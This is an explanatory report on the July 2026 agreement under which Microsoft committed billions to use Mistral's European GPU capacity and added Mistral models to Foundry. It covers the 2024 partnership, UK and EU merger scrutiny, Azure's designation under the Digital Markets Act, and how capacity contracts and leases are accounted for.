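# The July 2026 Microsoft–Mistral agreement on European computing capacity and AI models

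## What was agreed in July 2026 and who the two companies are

On 21 July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral, a French developer of AI models, announced that Microsoft would spend several billion dollars to use part of Mistral's growing data-centre capacity in Europe and would offer Mistral's models through more of its own products. The companies did not disclose the exact price, the length of the contract or the amount of computing power it covers. Microsoft took no new stake in Mistral.

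The announcement has three parts. The first is a financial commitment under which Microsoft will use Mistral's European GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, to develop AI and to deliver its own cloud and AI services. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) call this a "multibillion dollar commitment" in their joint statement. They add that Mistral's expansion will draw on "thousands" of Vera Rubin GPUs, the latest generation from the American chip designer Nvidia, but they do not give Microsoft's share.

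The second part covers distribution. Microsoft added two Mistral models, the general-purpose Medium 3.5 and the document reader OCR 4, to Microsoft Foundry, a cloud platform where developers choose, adapt and deploy AI models. It also added Medium 3.5 to Copilot Studio, which organisations use to build their own AI assistants.

The third part covers where customers can run these models. They can use Azure, Microsoft's public cloud, or machines on their own premises, either connected to Azure or with no outside connection. For both on-premises options, Microsoft supplies Azure Local, a version of its cloud software that runs on a customer's own hardware. A manufacturer could analyse production data inside the plant this way, and a hospital could keep patient records in the building.

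The joint statement does not link the first part to the other two. Choosing Medium 3.5 in Foundry does not give a company capacity on Mistral's machines, and Microsoft can use those machines for work unrelated to Mistral's models.

### The statement, the interview and the headlines

Several of the best-known facts about the agreement are not in the joint statement but come from a Reuters interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Dastin reported on the interview the same day in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Smith said the deal included no new financial stake. Mensch declined to give specifics of the contract.

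Dastin also places the data centres in France, where the companies wrote only "Europe-based", and describes the capacity, in the reporter's own words, as an alternative to "U.S.-controlled infrastructure" for regulated industries. Smith said the partnership would combine American and European technology in a way that provides "continuous and assured access". A customer who reaches a French data centre through Azure is still buying from an American company, so Dastin's description goes further than Smith's.

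Press interpretations went even further. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, wrote that Microsoft will "fund" Mistral's build-out, and the Reuters headline has the same verb. Readers could easily take this to mean that Microsoft pays for construction. In the joint statement, Microsoft commits to using capacity, which is closer to signing a lease than to paying for the building, though a large enough lease can help an owner borrow.

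Hsiao (2026), in *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI*, read the deal as a response to worries among European executives and government ministries about whether companies can run advanced AI without ceding control of their data to US-operated infrastructure. That may well be why customers are interested, but it is an incomplete account of what Microsoft bought, because the companies also say the new capacity will help meet ordinary growth in demand for Microsoft's cloud.

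### Compute, GPUs and megawatts

In the AI industry, "compute" means the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. High-end chips are scarce, so AI developers with spare machines have found buyers for their capacity. In May 2026, for instance, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to supply compute to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*.

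Most of this capacity comes from GPUs, or graphics processing units. Engineers first designed them to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at once. AI models need the same thing because most of their computation is multiplying very large tables of numbers. Mistral trained its biggest model, Large 4, on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs in its own European data centres.

In training, GPUs create the model by working through large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. When Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, it served outside users from the same infrastructure it had used to train the model, and it continued training the model for three more weeks. A training run eventually ends, but demand for inference lasts as long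 as people use the model and grows with the number of users. The companies intend the Vera Rubin machines for both training and inference.

Operators usually state the size of a data centre in megawatts, meaning the electrical power it can supply to its equipment. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, put the cluster that trained Large 4 at 10 megawatts (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). If that figure and the 3,800 GPUs describe the same machines, each GPU accounts for about 2.6 kilowatts, including its share of the supporting equipment. That is roughly what an electric kettle draws while boiling. Newer chips generally do more computing with the same power, so ten megawatts of Vera Rubin systems should outperform ten megawatts of the older chips.

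Hyperscalers and neoclouds dominate the market for rented compute. A hyperscaler runs cloud services of every sort from a very large fleet of data centres. Microsoft is one of the few hyperscalers, and had more than 400 data centres in October 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an advisory firm that follows the company. A neocloud is a newer and narrower business that mainly rents out GPUs. Microsoft is a customer of one neocloud, Lambda. Digital Watch's *Microsoft partners with Lambda in multibillion AI infrastructure deal* describes a multi-year agreement between them for tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. So Microsoft was already renting from smaller suppliers before it turned to Mistral. Mistral fits neither label well, because it rents out GPUs as a neocloud does but also trains its own models on them.

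### Open weights

With a closed model, the customer sends each request to servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Anyone can download the parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model under a licence and run it on their own machines. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in this way at the end of October 2026.

The difference mattered in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. With public weights, Stock told Nolan, "it's impossible to cut off access". This is true of copies that customers already have, but the developer may decide to keep the next version closed. It also doesn't apply to hardware, since a company that downloads a trillion-parameter model still has to find the GPUs to run it.

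Open weights also make the third part of the July announcement workable. A site with no outside connection can run a model only if the whole model is stored there, and according to Dastin, Azure Local customers will have the option to run Mistral's "open" models.

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had been a researcher at Google DeepMind, and the other two came from Meta. They released their first open model, Mistral 7B, later that year. The company's models have generally trailed the best American ones. Large 4 has narrowed the gap, but it scores 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

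Mistral sells mainly to large organisations. In September 2026, its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* reported that it operated in 20 countries and had more than 125 enterprise customers, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the bank HSBC. France's armed forces are also a customer. *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that about 40% of Mistral's revenue comes from clients in the US and elsewhere outside Europe, although its public image is that of Europe's own AI developer.

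Mistral has grown quickly. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that it employed 1,000 people, up from 15 in 2023, when it worked with its first customer, the bank BNP Paribas. Mensch put annualised revenue at more than $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier (Sharecast News, 2026). In September, the finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that annual recurring revenue should reach $1 billion by the end of the year (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*).

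Annualised and recurring revenue figures project the pace of sales at one moment over twelve months, so for a growing company they are well above the money it has actually received. In May, Mistral set a target of €1 billion (about $1.17 billion) in revenue for 2026. If its annualised revenue rose steadily from $400 million in February to $1 billion in December, its revenue for the whole year would be roughly $700 million. Either Mistral expects a very strong autumn, or the May target also referred to annualised revenue.

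Investors valued Mistral at around €21 billion ($24 billion) in September 2026, when it raised €3 billion. Anthropic's valuation at the time was $965 billion, about forty times as much.

Selling compute is the newest part of Mistral's business. In June 2025 it launched Mistral Compute, which builds and rents out GPU capacity. A planned data centre with 13,800 Nvidia GPUs was to bring its total to 44 megawatts, and it aims for 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres*. The target for 2030 is 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). Microsoft is therefore committing to a supplier most of whose intended capacity does not yet exist. Mistral also wants other customers for this capacity, and in August 2026 it introduced European Compute Units, an instrument that gathers long-term commitments from other companies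 so that it can build more (Mistral, 2026).

### Microsoft

Microsoft deals with Mistral in several roles, the largest of which is cloud provider. According to Foley (2026), Azure passed $100 billion in annual revenue for the first time in the financial year that ended in June 2026, and it grew 43% in the last quarter of that year. Foley expected customers to face capacity constraints for the foreseeable future. Microsoft gets its computing capacity from its own data centres, leased buildings and outside suppliers, and the July agreement makes Mistral one of those suppliers.

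Microsoft also distributes other companies' models through Foundry. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Foundry had 80,000 customers in October 2025, including 80% of the Fortune 500, CIO Dive reported. Mistral has about 125 enterprise customers, so a Foundry listing considerably extends its reach, although it guarantees no sales and Mistral's models compete there with many others. Smith told the *Wall Street Journal* that Microsoft earns from the cloud services and Mistral from the use of its models, according to 李's Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, *微软再度加码欧洲AI布局，与Mistral签署"数十亿美元"数据中心合作协议*.

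Microsoft is also an investor in Mistral and in at least one of its rivals. It remains a major backer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and has a partnership worth billions of dollars with Anthropic. It has held a stake in Mistral since the companies' first agreement in 2024, but did not take part in the September 2026 funding round. Under the 2024 agreement, Microsoft gave Mistral access to Azure's machines to develop its models, while under the 2026 agreement Microsoft pays Mistral for access to computing capacity.

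The two companies are still very unequal in size. The $1 billion of recurring revenue that Mistral hopes to reach is about 1% of Azure's revenue. Microsoft's commitment is therefore large for Mistral. Even if "multibillion" means only $2 billion, Microsoft has promised Mistral twice the recurring revenue it hopes to reach, though over a number of years that neither company has disclosed.

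## From the 2024 investment to the 2026 agreement

Microsoft first offered a Mistral model in November 2023, when it added Mistral 7B to Azure's model catalogue for developers. Mistral was then seven months old. On 26 February 2024, the two companies announced a formal partnership in which Mistral would buy computing power from Microsoft.

### The February 2024 partnership

Microsoft described a multi-year arrangement for compute, sales and research. Mistral could use Azure's supercomputers to train its main models and run them for customers. Microsoft would sell Mistral's commercial models, starting with Mistral Large, the most capable at the time. The companies would also look into training specialised models for selected customers, including public bodies in Europe.

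Mistral also committed to using Azure's machines and to offering its flagship commercial models on Azure, each for a number of years, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024). Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined the terms that spring and published these findings with the confidential figures redacted.

Selling through Azure gave Mistral access to customers it could hardly have reached alone with its small workforce, which MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* put at a few dozen. Large companies often commit in advance to spending a certain sum on Azure, and Microsoft let them count purchases of Mistral's models towards it. A company with part of that sum unspent could therefore try Mistral Large with money it had already committed. The early users Microsoft named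 were all French: the electrical-equipment maker Schneider Electric, the medical booking service Doctolib and the shipping line CMA CGM.

### How €15 million could become shares

Microsoft also invested €15 million in Mistral. On the day of the announcement, a spokesperson told Reuters that Microsoft held no stake in the company. Microsoft later added that the investment would convert into equity in Mistral's next funding round, as The Star's *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny* (2024) reported.

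Both statements were accurate, because Microsoft had bought convertible bonds, which are loans that can turn into shares, in this case when Mistral next raised money from investors. Until then Microsoft was a lender with no votes. Start-ups favor these loans because nobody has to agree on what the company is worth when the loan is made. The investors in the next round settle a share price, and the loan converts at that price or at a discount to it.

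Microsoft's eventual stake therefore depended on Mistral's future valuation. Investors had valued Mistral at about $2 billion in December 2023, and on that basis the CMA calculated that Microsoft would own less than 1%. If the next round tripled the valuation, Microsoft's €15 million would convert into less than 0.3%, leaving aside any discount. Microsoft was also a small lender. Its bonds made up an eighth of a €120 million issue in which Nvidia invested more, and Mistral had already raised almost €500 million in total, according to SpaceDaily's *Microsoft partners with French AI 'trailblazer'* (2024).

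In July 2026 Dastin counted Microsoft among Mistral's existing investors, which suggests the bonds had converted by then. Microsoft did not buy shares in the September 2026 round, so the new shares reduced whatever percentage it held.

### From buying compute to selling it

Mistral never relied on Azure alone. In 2024 another supplier, whose name the CMA redacted, provided most of its compute and had contracts to continue doing so for nearly all of the Azure commitment's term. According to NVIDIA, Mistral was also one of more than 150 start-ups with access to Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris.

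Mistral also sold its models through several other companies, including Microsoft's main competitors. Mistral Large was first available on Azure and Mistral's own platform, but by mid-May 2024 customers could also get it through Amazon's Bedrock service and the data company Snowflake. That July, Mistral released Large 2 on Azure, Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and IBM's watsonx. Large 3 launched on both Microsoft's and Amazon's platforms in December 2025.

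The larger change came in June 2025, when Mistral and Nvidia announced the platform that became Mistral Compute. Until then, Mistral had rented most of its machines. It now planned to install 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Vera Rubin, in a first phase and to expand to more sites in 2026. Customers would build and run their own AI applications on the platform, using open models from Mistral or other developers. Mensch said it would serve enterprises and the public sector, "ensuring full control to businesses".

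Thirteen months later, Microsoft, one of the large American cloud companies, was a Mistral customer. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the agreement "gives us greater visibility to speed up the financing" of Mistral Compute, according to New Vision's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026). "Visibility" here means that Mistral knows more of its future income in advance, which matters to anyone lending it money for data centres.

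| | February 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies compute | Microsoft, one of several suppliers to Mistral | Mistral, one of several suppliers to Microsoft |
| Who pays for it | Mistral | Microsoft |
| Models added to Microsoft's platforms | Mistral Large | Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 |
| Investment by Microsoft | €15 million in convertible bonds | No new stake |
| Other joint work | Possible specialised models for selected customers | Joint sales plan, paid trials and Azure credits for customers |

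Distribution changed least between 2024 and 2026. In both years Mistral developed the models and Microsoft offered them to its cloud customers, and the 2026 agreement extends this arrangement with a joint sales plan. Microsoft and Mistral did not say in July whether Mistral's 2024 commitment to Azure was still in effect. If it was, each company is now buying computing capacity from the other.

### The European Commission's response in 2024

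The 2024 partnership caused an outcry in Brussels within a day. EU legislators had just finished negotiating the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, and Mistral had lobbied for exemptions, arguing that strict rules would hold European start-ups back against American rivals. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled when Mistral then took Microsoft's money. "European regulators have been played," said Kim van Sparrentak, who had worked on the act, and Alexandra Geese called for an investigation into a concentration of money and power, The Star reported. These complaints were mostly about lobbying and the size of American technology companies, while merger law deals with the narrower question of whether one company has gained control of another.

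The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, was already looking at agreements between large technology companies and AI developers. It had asked for views on competition in generative AI in January, before the Mistral partnership existed, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU looking at Microsoft's OpenAI investment*. The Mistral agreement became part of this wider exercise. ITPro's *Microsoft's Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned* reported that a spokesperson said the Commission had received the agreement and would analyse it. In April the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, met Mistral and wrote afterwards that early action could prevent a few large players from dominating AI, according to PYMNTS's *EU Antitrust Chief Margrethe Vestager Says AI Needs 'Vibrant Competition'*. The Commission did not open a formal merger case.

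To do so, it would have had to find "a change of control on a lasting basis", as a spokesperson said of Microsoft and OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). Control here means "decisive influence". Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer at the firm Fladgate, told ITPro that a company has decisive influence if it can affect how another business behaves, through either shareholder rights or a contract. Vestager said in June 2024 that even Microsoft's $13 billion partnership with OpenAI had not met this test (Malay Mail, 2024).

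Mistral was also too small for its purchase to meet the main EU threshold for merger review. Under that threshold, as set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711*, the merging companies need combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion, and at least two of them need more than €250 million each within the EU. Microsoft exceeds both figures, but Mistral's annualised revenue was only about $20 million as late as February 2025, so even an outright purchase in 2024 would have fallen short. National authorities can sometimes refer smaller deals to the European Commission, however.

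This protection is disappearing as Mistral grows. If its 2026 revenue is roughly $700 million and 60% of that is European, its European turnover will be around €360 million. Some of this will come from Britain and other countries outside the EU, but a deal that gave Microsoft control of Mistral in 2027 would probably still be large enough for the Commission to review.

### The British decision and "material influence"

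The CMA went further than Brussels in examining the partnership. It invited comments from 24 April to 9 May 2024, formally opened a merger inquiry on 16 May and closed it the next day, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024). It concluded that the partnership did not qualify for investigation. Fortune (2024) reported that the CMA was also looking at Amazon's investment in Anthropic and Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection AI in the same period.

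British law makes it easier than EU law does to treat a partnership as a merger. Two businesses legally merge when they "cease to be distinct", which can happen at any of three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes. Below it is de facto control, where a company controls another's policy in practice without a majority. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect another company's commercial policy, including its strategy. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, while the Commission found no lasting control under the EU test.

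For Mistral, the CMA looked at four ways in which Microsoft might have gained material influence, and also considered them together.

The CMA first considered votes and board seats. Microsoft would hold less than 1% of Mistral after conversion, could not block shareholder resolutions, and had no vetoes or board seat. Other shareholders, whose names the CMA redacted, held an absolute majority of the votes.

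The compute contract was harder to assess, because a developer of large models cannot work without GPUs. The CMA accepted that a compute supplier could gain material influence over a developer that came to depend on it. It would look for exclusivity, which would lock the developer in, and for limits on the developer's commercial freedom, such as restrictions on how it sells its own technology. Mistral's contract did not lock it in or limit its commercial freedom. Azure accounted for a "relatively modest proportion" of Mistral's contracted compute, and Mistral did not need Microsoft's consent for its business decisions.

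The CMA reasoned similarly about distribution. A cloud platform could put pressure on a developer if it became the only practical route to customers, but Mistral's models were already on sale through Amazon, Snowflake and Mistral's own platform. The CMA also thought the possible joint research projects in the agreement were unlikely to give Microsoft such influence over Mistral.

Some of the CMA's reasoning worried investors and developers more than the outcome reassured them. MLex called the grounds for suspecting material influence "threadbare at best" and argued that the dependency test was vague enough to cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer. The criticism is fair in that the CMA gave no figure for how much compute from one supplier would be too much. But it did say which contract terms would concern it, so companies could take them into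 account when drafting later agreements.

### Did Microsoft leave out equity to avoid scrutiny?

A subheading in Stanciuc's report on the July 2026 agreement called the absence of new equity "a careful answer to Brussels". This is somewhat plausible. Microsoft had seen how European politicians reacted to an investment of just €15 million, and less than four weeks before the new announcement, the Commission had told it that Azure should come under the EU's rules for dominant digital platforms.

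Leaving shares out of a deal is a poor way to escape merger control, though, because neither the EU nor the British test requires a share purchase. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains that a commercial agreement can meet the British test if it makes one company significantly dependent on the other. A contract worth billions could create more dependence than a stake of less than 1%. Equity would have mattered if Microsoft had wanted a large holding with a board seat or vetoes, but there is no sign that it did.

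For the 2026 contract itself to count as a merger, Mistral would have to depend on Microsoft's payments, since Microsoft is now the customer. In 2024 the CMA examined dependence on Microsoft's machines instead. The CMA lists customer-supplier relationships and financial dependency as possible sources of material influence, and gives the example of a lender that threatens to withdraw a loan unless the borrower follows a particular policy.

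The sums could be large enough to raise the issue. A hypothetical commitment of $2 billion over five years would bring Mistral $400 million a year, compared with the $1 billion in annual recurring revenue it hopes to reach by the end of 2026. If lenders financed data centres based on that income, losing it would hurt Mistral badly.

But a large payment gives Microsoft little influence if a firm contract obliges it to pay, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. Microsoft would have more influence if it could cancel easily, if it had exclusive rights to most of Mistral's capacity, or if Mistral needed its permission to sell compute or models to competitors. Neither company has published the terms that would show whether any of these conditions holds. Based on what they have disclosed, the agreement looks like an ordinary purchase of services, and the EU's requirement of lasting control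 would be especially hard to meet.

The companies may have left out equity because of regulators, but this is a journalist's inference, and neither company has said so. Dastin reported no explanation from Smith for the lack of a new stake. In their joint statement, the companies cite growing demand for Microsoft's cloud and AI services and the promises Microsoft made to Europe in 2025. Those reasons are enough to explain the structure, because Microsoft wanted computing capacity and already rented it from other companies.

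No competition authority is known to have opened a merger case on the July agreement. In Britain, the deadline may already have passed. The CMA normally has four months after a merger is completed and publicised to refer it for an in-depth investigation, and four months from the announcement ended on 21 November 2026. The deadline could be later if the CMA decided that Microsoft gained influence over Mistral only once Mistral had built the capacity and come to rely on the income. The CMA would also have to show that the deal met one of the size tests in British merger law, which depend on the companies' turnover or market shares in the UK.

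### Azure under the Digital Markets Act

On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated Azure and Amazon Web Services as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the first cloud services to come under that law. Unlike merger control, which applies when one company gains control of another, the DMA places continuing obligations on very large digital platforms, whoever their partners are.

A service normally qualifies by its size, which includes having at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that cloud providers had avoided designation because they mostly sell through contracts with companies, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission can still designate a service below those numbers after a market investigation, and it opened separate investigations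 into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025.

The European Commission published its preliminary view on 25 June 2026. Among the reasons it gave in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) were the two companies' AI tools and partnerships, which had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". AI was increasing demand for cloud services, and Azure and Amazon appeared to capture much of the increase. The July agreement with Mistral fits this description fairly well, because a customer that wants a French model can now get one in Foundry and remain on Azure. Another AI partnership would therefore have been an odd way to placate the Commission, whether or not it involved shares.

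The final decision confirmed most of this reasoning. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* describes strong dependence on the two clouds, whose proprietary technical features make it hard for businesses to leave, and large AI investments that reinforce the problem. Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft criticised regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules*).

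Microsoft has six months, until early June 2027, to make Azure comply. It will have to let customers move their data out continuously and in real time, and it must not restrict them from switching between software services they access through Azure. These obligations should make it easier for a company that uses Mistral's models in Foundry to take its data to another provider. They presumably also cover Azure services that run on Mistral's GPUs, since customers still buy those services from Microsoft. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

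The practical effect of this is uncertain. Kirkwood points out that legislators wrote few of the DMA's obligations with cloud computing in mind. The Commission is still examining that weakness in a third investigation, also opened in November 2025.

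## What Microsoft is paying for

Microsoft has agreed to pay to use some of Mistral's GPUs in Europe. The companies have published very little about what Microsoft will receive, and most of it is in one bullet point and a subtitle in their joint statement.

### The wording of the agreement

The subtitle refers to Microsoft's commitment to "leverage part of this capacity", meaning the capacity Mistral is adding in Europe. The rest could go to other customers and Mistral's own training runs. Much of this capacity probably did not exist in July. Microsoft and Mistral describe an expansion with Vera Rubin GPUs, and on Microsoft's earnings call of 29 July, Nadella said Microsoft "will be" among the first cloud providers to deploy Vera Rubin systems (Microsoft, 2026). If Microsoft had not yet deployed them, Mistral very likely had not either.

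The bullet point lists two uses for the GPUs. The first is "AI development", but the companies do not specify whose. Microsoft trains its own MAI models, and its cloud customers train and adapt models on Azure, so it could mean either or both. The second is delivering Microsoft's "cloud and AI services", which could include anything from Azure to the Copilot assistants.

Neither use limits Microsoft to running Mistral's models. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors on the same call to think of Azure's infrastructure as "being pretty fungible", because the same machines can run whichever model a customer picks. Microsoft could therefore run OpenAI's models on Mistral's GPUs, unless the contract forbids it.

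"Multibillion" implies a price of at least $2 billion and sets no upper limit. The figure presumably covers the whole contract.

Besides the price, the length of the contract and Microsoft's share of the GPUs, several other terms are unknown:

- The companies have not said when Microsoft's use begins.
- They have not named the sites.
- They have not said whether Microsoft has exclusive use of any data centre, or first call on capacity that Mistral builds later.
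- Nobody outside the companies knows what Mistral owes if it delivers late, or what Microsoft owes if it leaves early.

A $2 billion contract would bring Mistral about $670 million a year if it lasted three years and $200 million a year if it lasted ten.

### Using, funding and investing

Journalists described the agreement as three different transactions. Agence France-Presse, in a report that New Vision carried, called it a deal to "rent" infrastructure. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft invests billions in European AI expansion of Mistral* (2026) called it an investment, and Stanciuc wrote that Microsoft would "bankroll a large slice" of Mistral's build-out. Some reports mixed these accounts. Tolomia's *Microsoft is deepening its Mistral partnership with a multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal* (2026) describes Microsoft as pledging billions "to fund" Mistral's data centres in one paragraph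 and as using their capacity in the next. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft et Mistral renforcent leur partenariat dans l'IA* describes both Microsoft's reliance on Mistral's GPUs and a financial commitment meant to support their construction.

The joint statement's wording is partly responsible for the confusion. Its summary says Microsoft will use the GPUs, but the main text refers only to an agreement "focused on expanding AI infrastructure in Europe". A reader who started with the main text could reasonably conclude that Microsoft was paying for construction.

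| | Using capacity | Funding construction | Investing in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Microsoft pays for | Computing over an agreed period | Buildings and GPUs before they are in service | Shares in Mistral |
| What it has when the deal ends | No further claim | Repayment, or a claim on the assets | A stake it can keep or sell |
| What it loses if Mistral fails | Future capacity, and any money paid in advance | Potentially all the money it put in | Potentially the whole stake |
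| Evidence for it in July 2026 | The joint statement | Press reports only | None; Smith ruled out a new stake |

"Use" is the best supported of the three verbs. "Invest" is wrong if it means buying shares. "Fund" may be accurate, because customers in this market sometimes pay part of the price in advance, and the supplier spends that money on GPUs. If Microsoft did this, it would be funding construction while buying only the use of the machines.

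Neither company has mentioned an advance payment. The "greater visibility" that Mistral described to AFP suggests future income, which is slight evidence against a large upfront payment, though Mistral could receive both.

### France or Europe?

The detail that the data centres are in France comes from Dastin, not the joint statement. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft* (2026) wrongly attributes it to Microsoft's announcement, and TechCentral.ie repeats it in almost the same words as Reuters. Both probably took it from Dastin, who may have heard it from Smith or Mensch.

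The first machines may well be in France, since in July Mistral had a working data centre outside Paris and was still building another in Sweden. But a contract for "Europe-based" capacity would also let Mistral supply Microsoft from Sweden, or from somewhere it has not yet announced.

For many customers this makes no difference, since both countries are in the EU. A ministry or hospital that has to keep its data in France would need a contract in which Microsoft promises a French site. The companies have not said whether customers will be able to choose Mistral's data centres or Azure will assign work to them as it does to other machines.

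### How capacity commitments work

A capacity commitment is a promise to pay for a given amount of compute over a given period. The features described below are general industry practice, and the published terms do not show which of them Microsoft and Mistral agreed on. The word "commitment" does suggest that Microsoft has to pay a minimum sum.

A customer that rents GPUs by the hour can stop at any time, but may find none free when it needs them. Under a commitment, the supplier first reserves machines for a customer, often whole halls of them, and cannot rent them to anyone else without permission.

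In exchange, the customer usually pays whether or not it uses the machines, an arrangement known as "take or pay". For example, if Microsoft had promised $400 million a year and used only half of its machines in the first year, it would still owe the full amount, and each hour of computing it used would cost twice as much as planned. The customer takes on the risk of weak demand so that the supplier has an income it can show to a bank when it wants to borrow.

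In large computing contracts, the supplier usually hands over the machines in batches, and the customer starts paying for each batch once it passes testing. The contract sets delivery dates, usually with some compensation for delays and a right to cancel a batch that is very late. These clauses matter most when the supplier hasn't finished building, as with Mistral. If this contract follows the usual pattern, Microsoft may have paid little or nothing so far.

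Advance payments help the supplier buy equipment, because chip and server makers want payment long before the supplier collects any rent. The customer may get a lower price in return, but could lose the advance if the supplier fails.

A supplier that has borrowed to buy GPUs needs the customer's payments to continue until it has repaid the loan, and its lenders will look closely at any clause that lets the customer leave early. The customer wants to be able to leave if the machines are late or keep breaking down. Under a common compromise, the customer can terminate if the supplier fails to perform, but must pay most of the remaining sum if the customer changes its mind.

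A fixed price also exposes both companies to changes in GPU rents. Microsoft will pay more than the market rate if rents fall because newer chips do more work for the same money, and Mistral will receive less than the market rate if rents rise. Rents were high in July 2026. Hood said demand exceeded supply and pointed to prices on the spot market, where customers rent machines without a long commitment.

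Mistral's European Compute Units are also advance commitments. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the buyers include ASML, Capgemini and three other organisations. Microsoft and these buyers will presumably rely on the same construction programme, so a delay could affect all of them. The contracts will determine who gets the first machines.

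### Looking for the contract in Microsoft's accounts

As a listed company, Microsoft has to publish its main obligations. Its accounts contain almost nothing about the Mistral agreement, but they show how much capacity it has promised to pay for elsewhere.

Microsoft's annual report for the year to 30 June 2026 lists $194.1 billion of purchase commitments, which relate mainly to data centres and include take-or-pay contracts. About $169 billion falls due within a year, so most of the total is for things Microsoft will receive soon, such as equipment it has already ordered.

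The leases run much longer. Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier. They start between the financial years 2027 and 2033 and last from one to 20 years. The full amount is not yet a certain cost because, as BTW Media points out, Microsoft had not yet obtained the right to use the assets and some of the leases still depend on contractual conditions.

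These figures end three weeks before the Mistral announcement, so they don't include the contract if the companies signed it in July. Even if they signed earlier, nobody could pick it out, because a $5 billion contract would be only about 1.5% of the total for leases that had not begun.

The earnings calls add little. On 29 July, eight days after the announcement, Nadella mentioned Mistral in his prepared remarks only as a supplier of models for Microsoft's "Sovereign Cloud", its range of services for customers who want more control over their data and operations. He did not mention the GPUs, possibly because a commitment worth billions is small relative to Microsoft's capital expenditure, which was $41 billion for that quarter alone.

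Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that spending rose again in the following quarter, to $45.2 billion, below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion. At that rate, Microsoft spends $2 billion about every four days. About three-quarters of the money went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, according to 陆 (2026) in *微软最新财报出炉*, a Chinese report on the October results that does not mention Mistral.

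#### A lease or a service?

The capital expenditure figure may not include the Mistral contract, depending on how Microsoft's accountants classify it. Under US accounting rules, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control of a particular asset for a period. If the contract reserves specific racks of GPUs and Microsoft decides what runs on them, it probably contains a lease. If Mistral promises an amount of computing capacity and can freely move Microsoft's work between machines, Microsoft is buying a service.

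Microsoft records the cost of a service when it receives the service, but it records a lease on its balance sheet at the start, as both an asset and a debt. A finance lease resembles a purchase, for example because it covers most of the asset's useful life, while an operating lease is closer to ordinary renting. Hood said Microsoft includes finance leases in capital expenditure but excludes operating leases.

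This distinction changed Microsoft's published figures in July, when Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. Many companies treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of an asset's life. A 15-year lease used to cover all of a building's estimated life and now covers 60%, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases. Hood lowered the capital expenditure forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion for this reason and said the underlying investment plans had not changed.

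GPUs wear out or become outdated much sooner than buildings. If Microsoft leased Mistral's GPUs for five years and expected them to last six, the lease would cover 83% of their expected life, and Microsoft would probably count it as capital expenditure. It would not count the same payments as capital expenditure if they were for a computing service. If the agreement is such a lease, the journalists who wrote "invest" would be right in an accounting sense, even though Microsoft bought no shares and would not own the machines.

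### Microsoft's contracts with other suppliers

Microsoft has signed several agreements of this kind with neoclouds. Digital Watch gives the value of the Lambda contract only as "multibillion", but some of the other agreements are much better documented.

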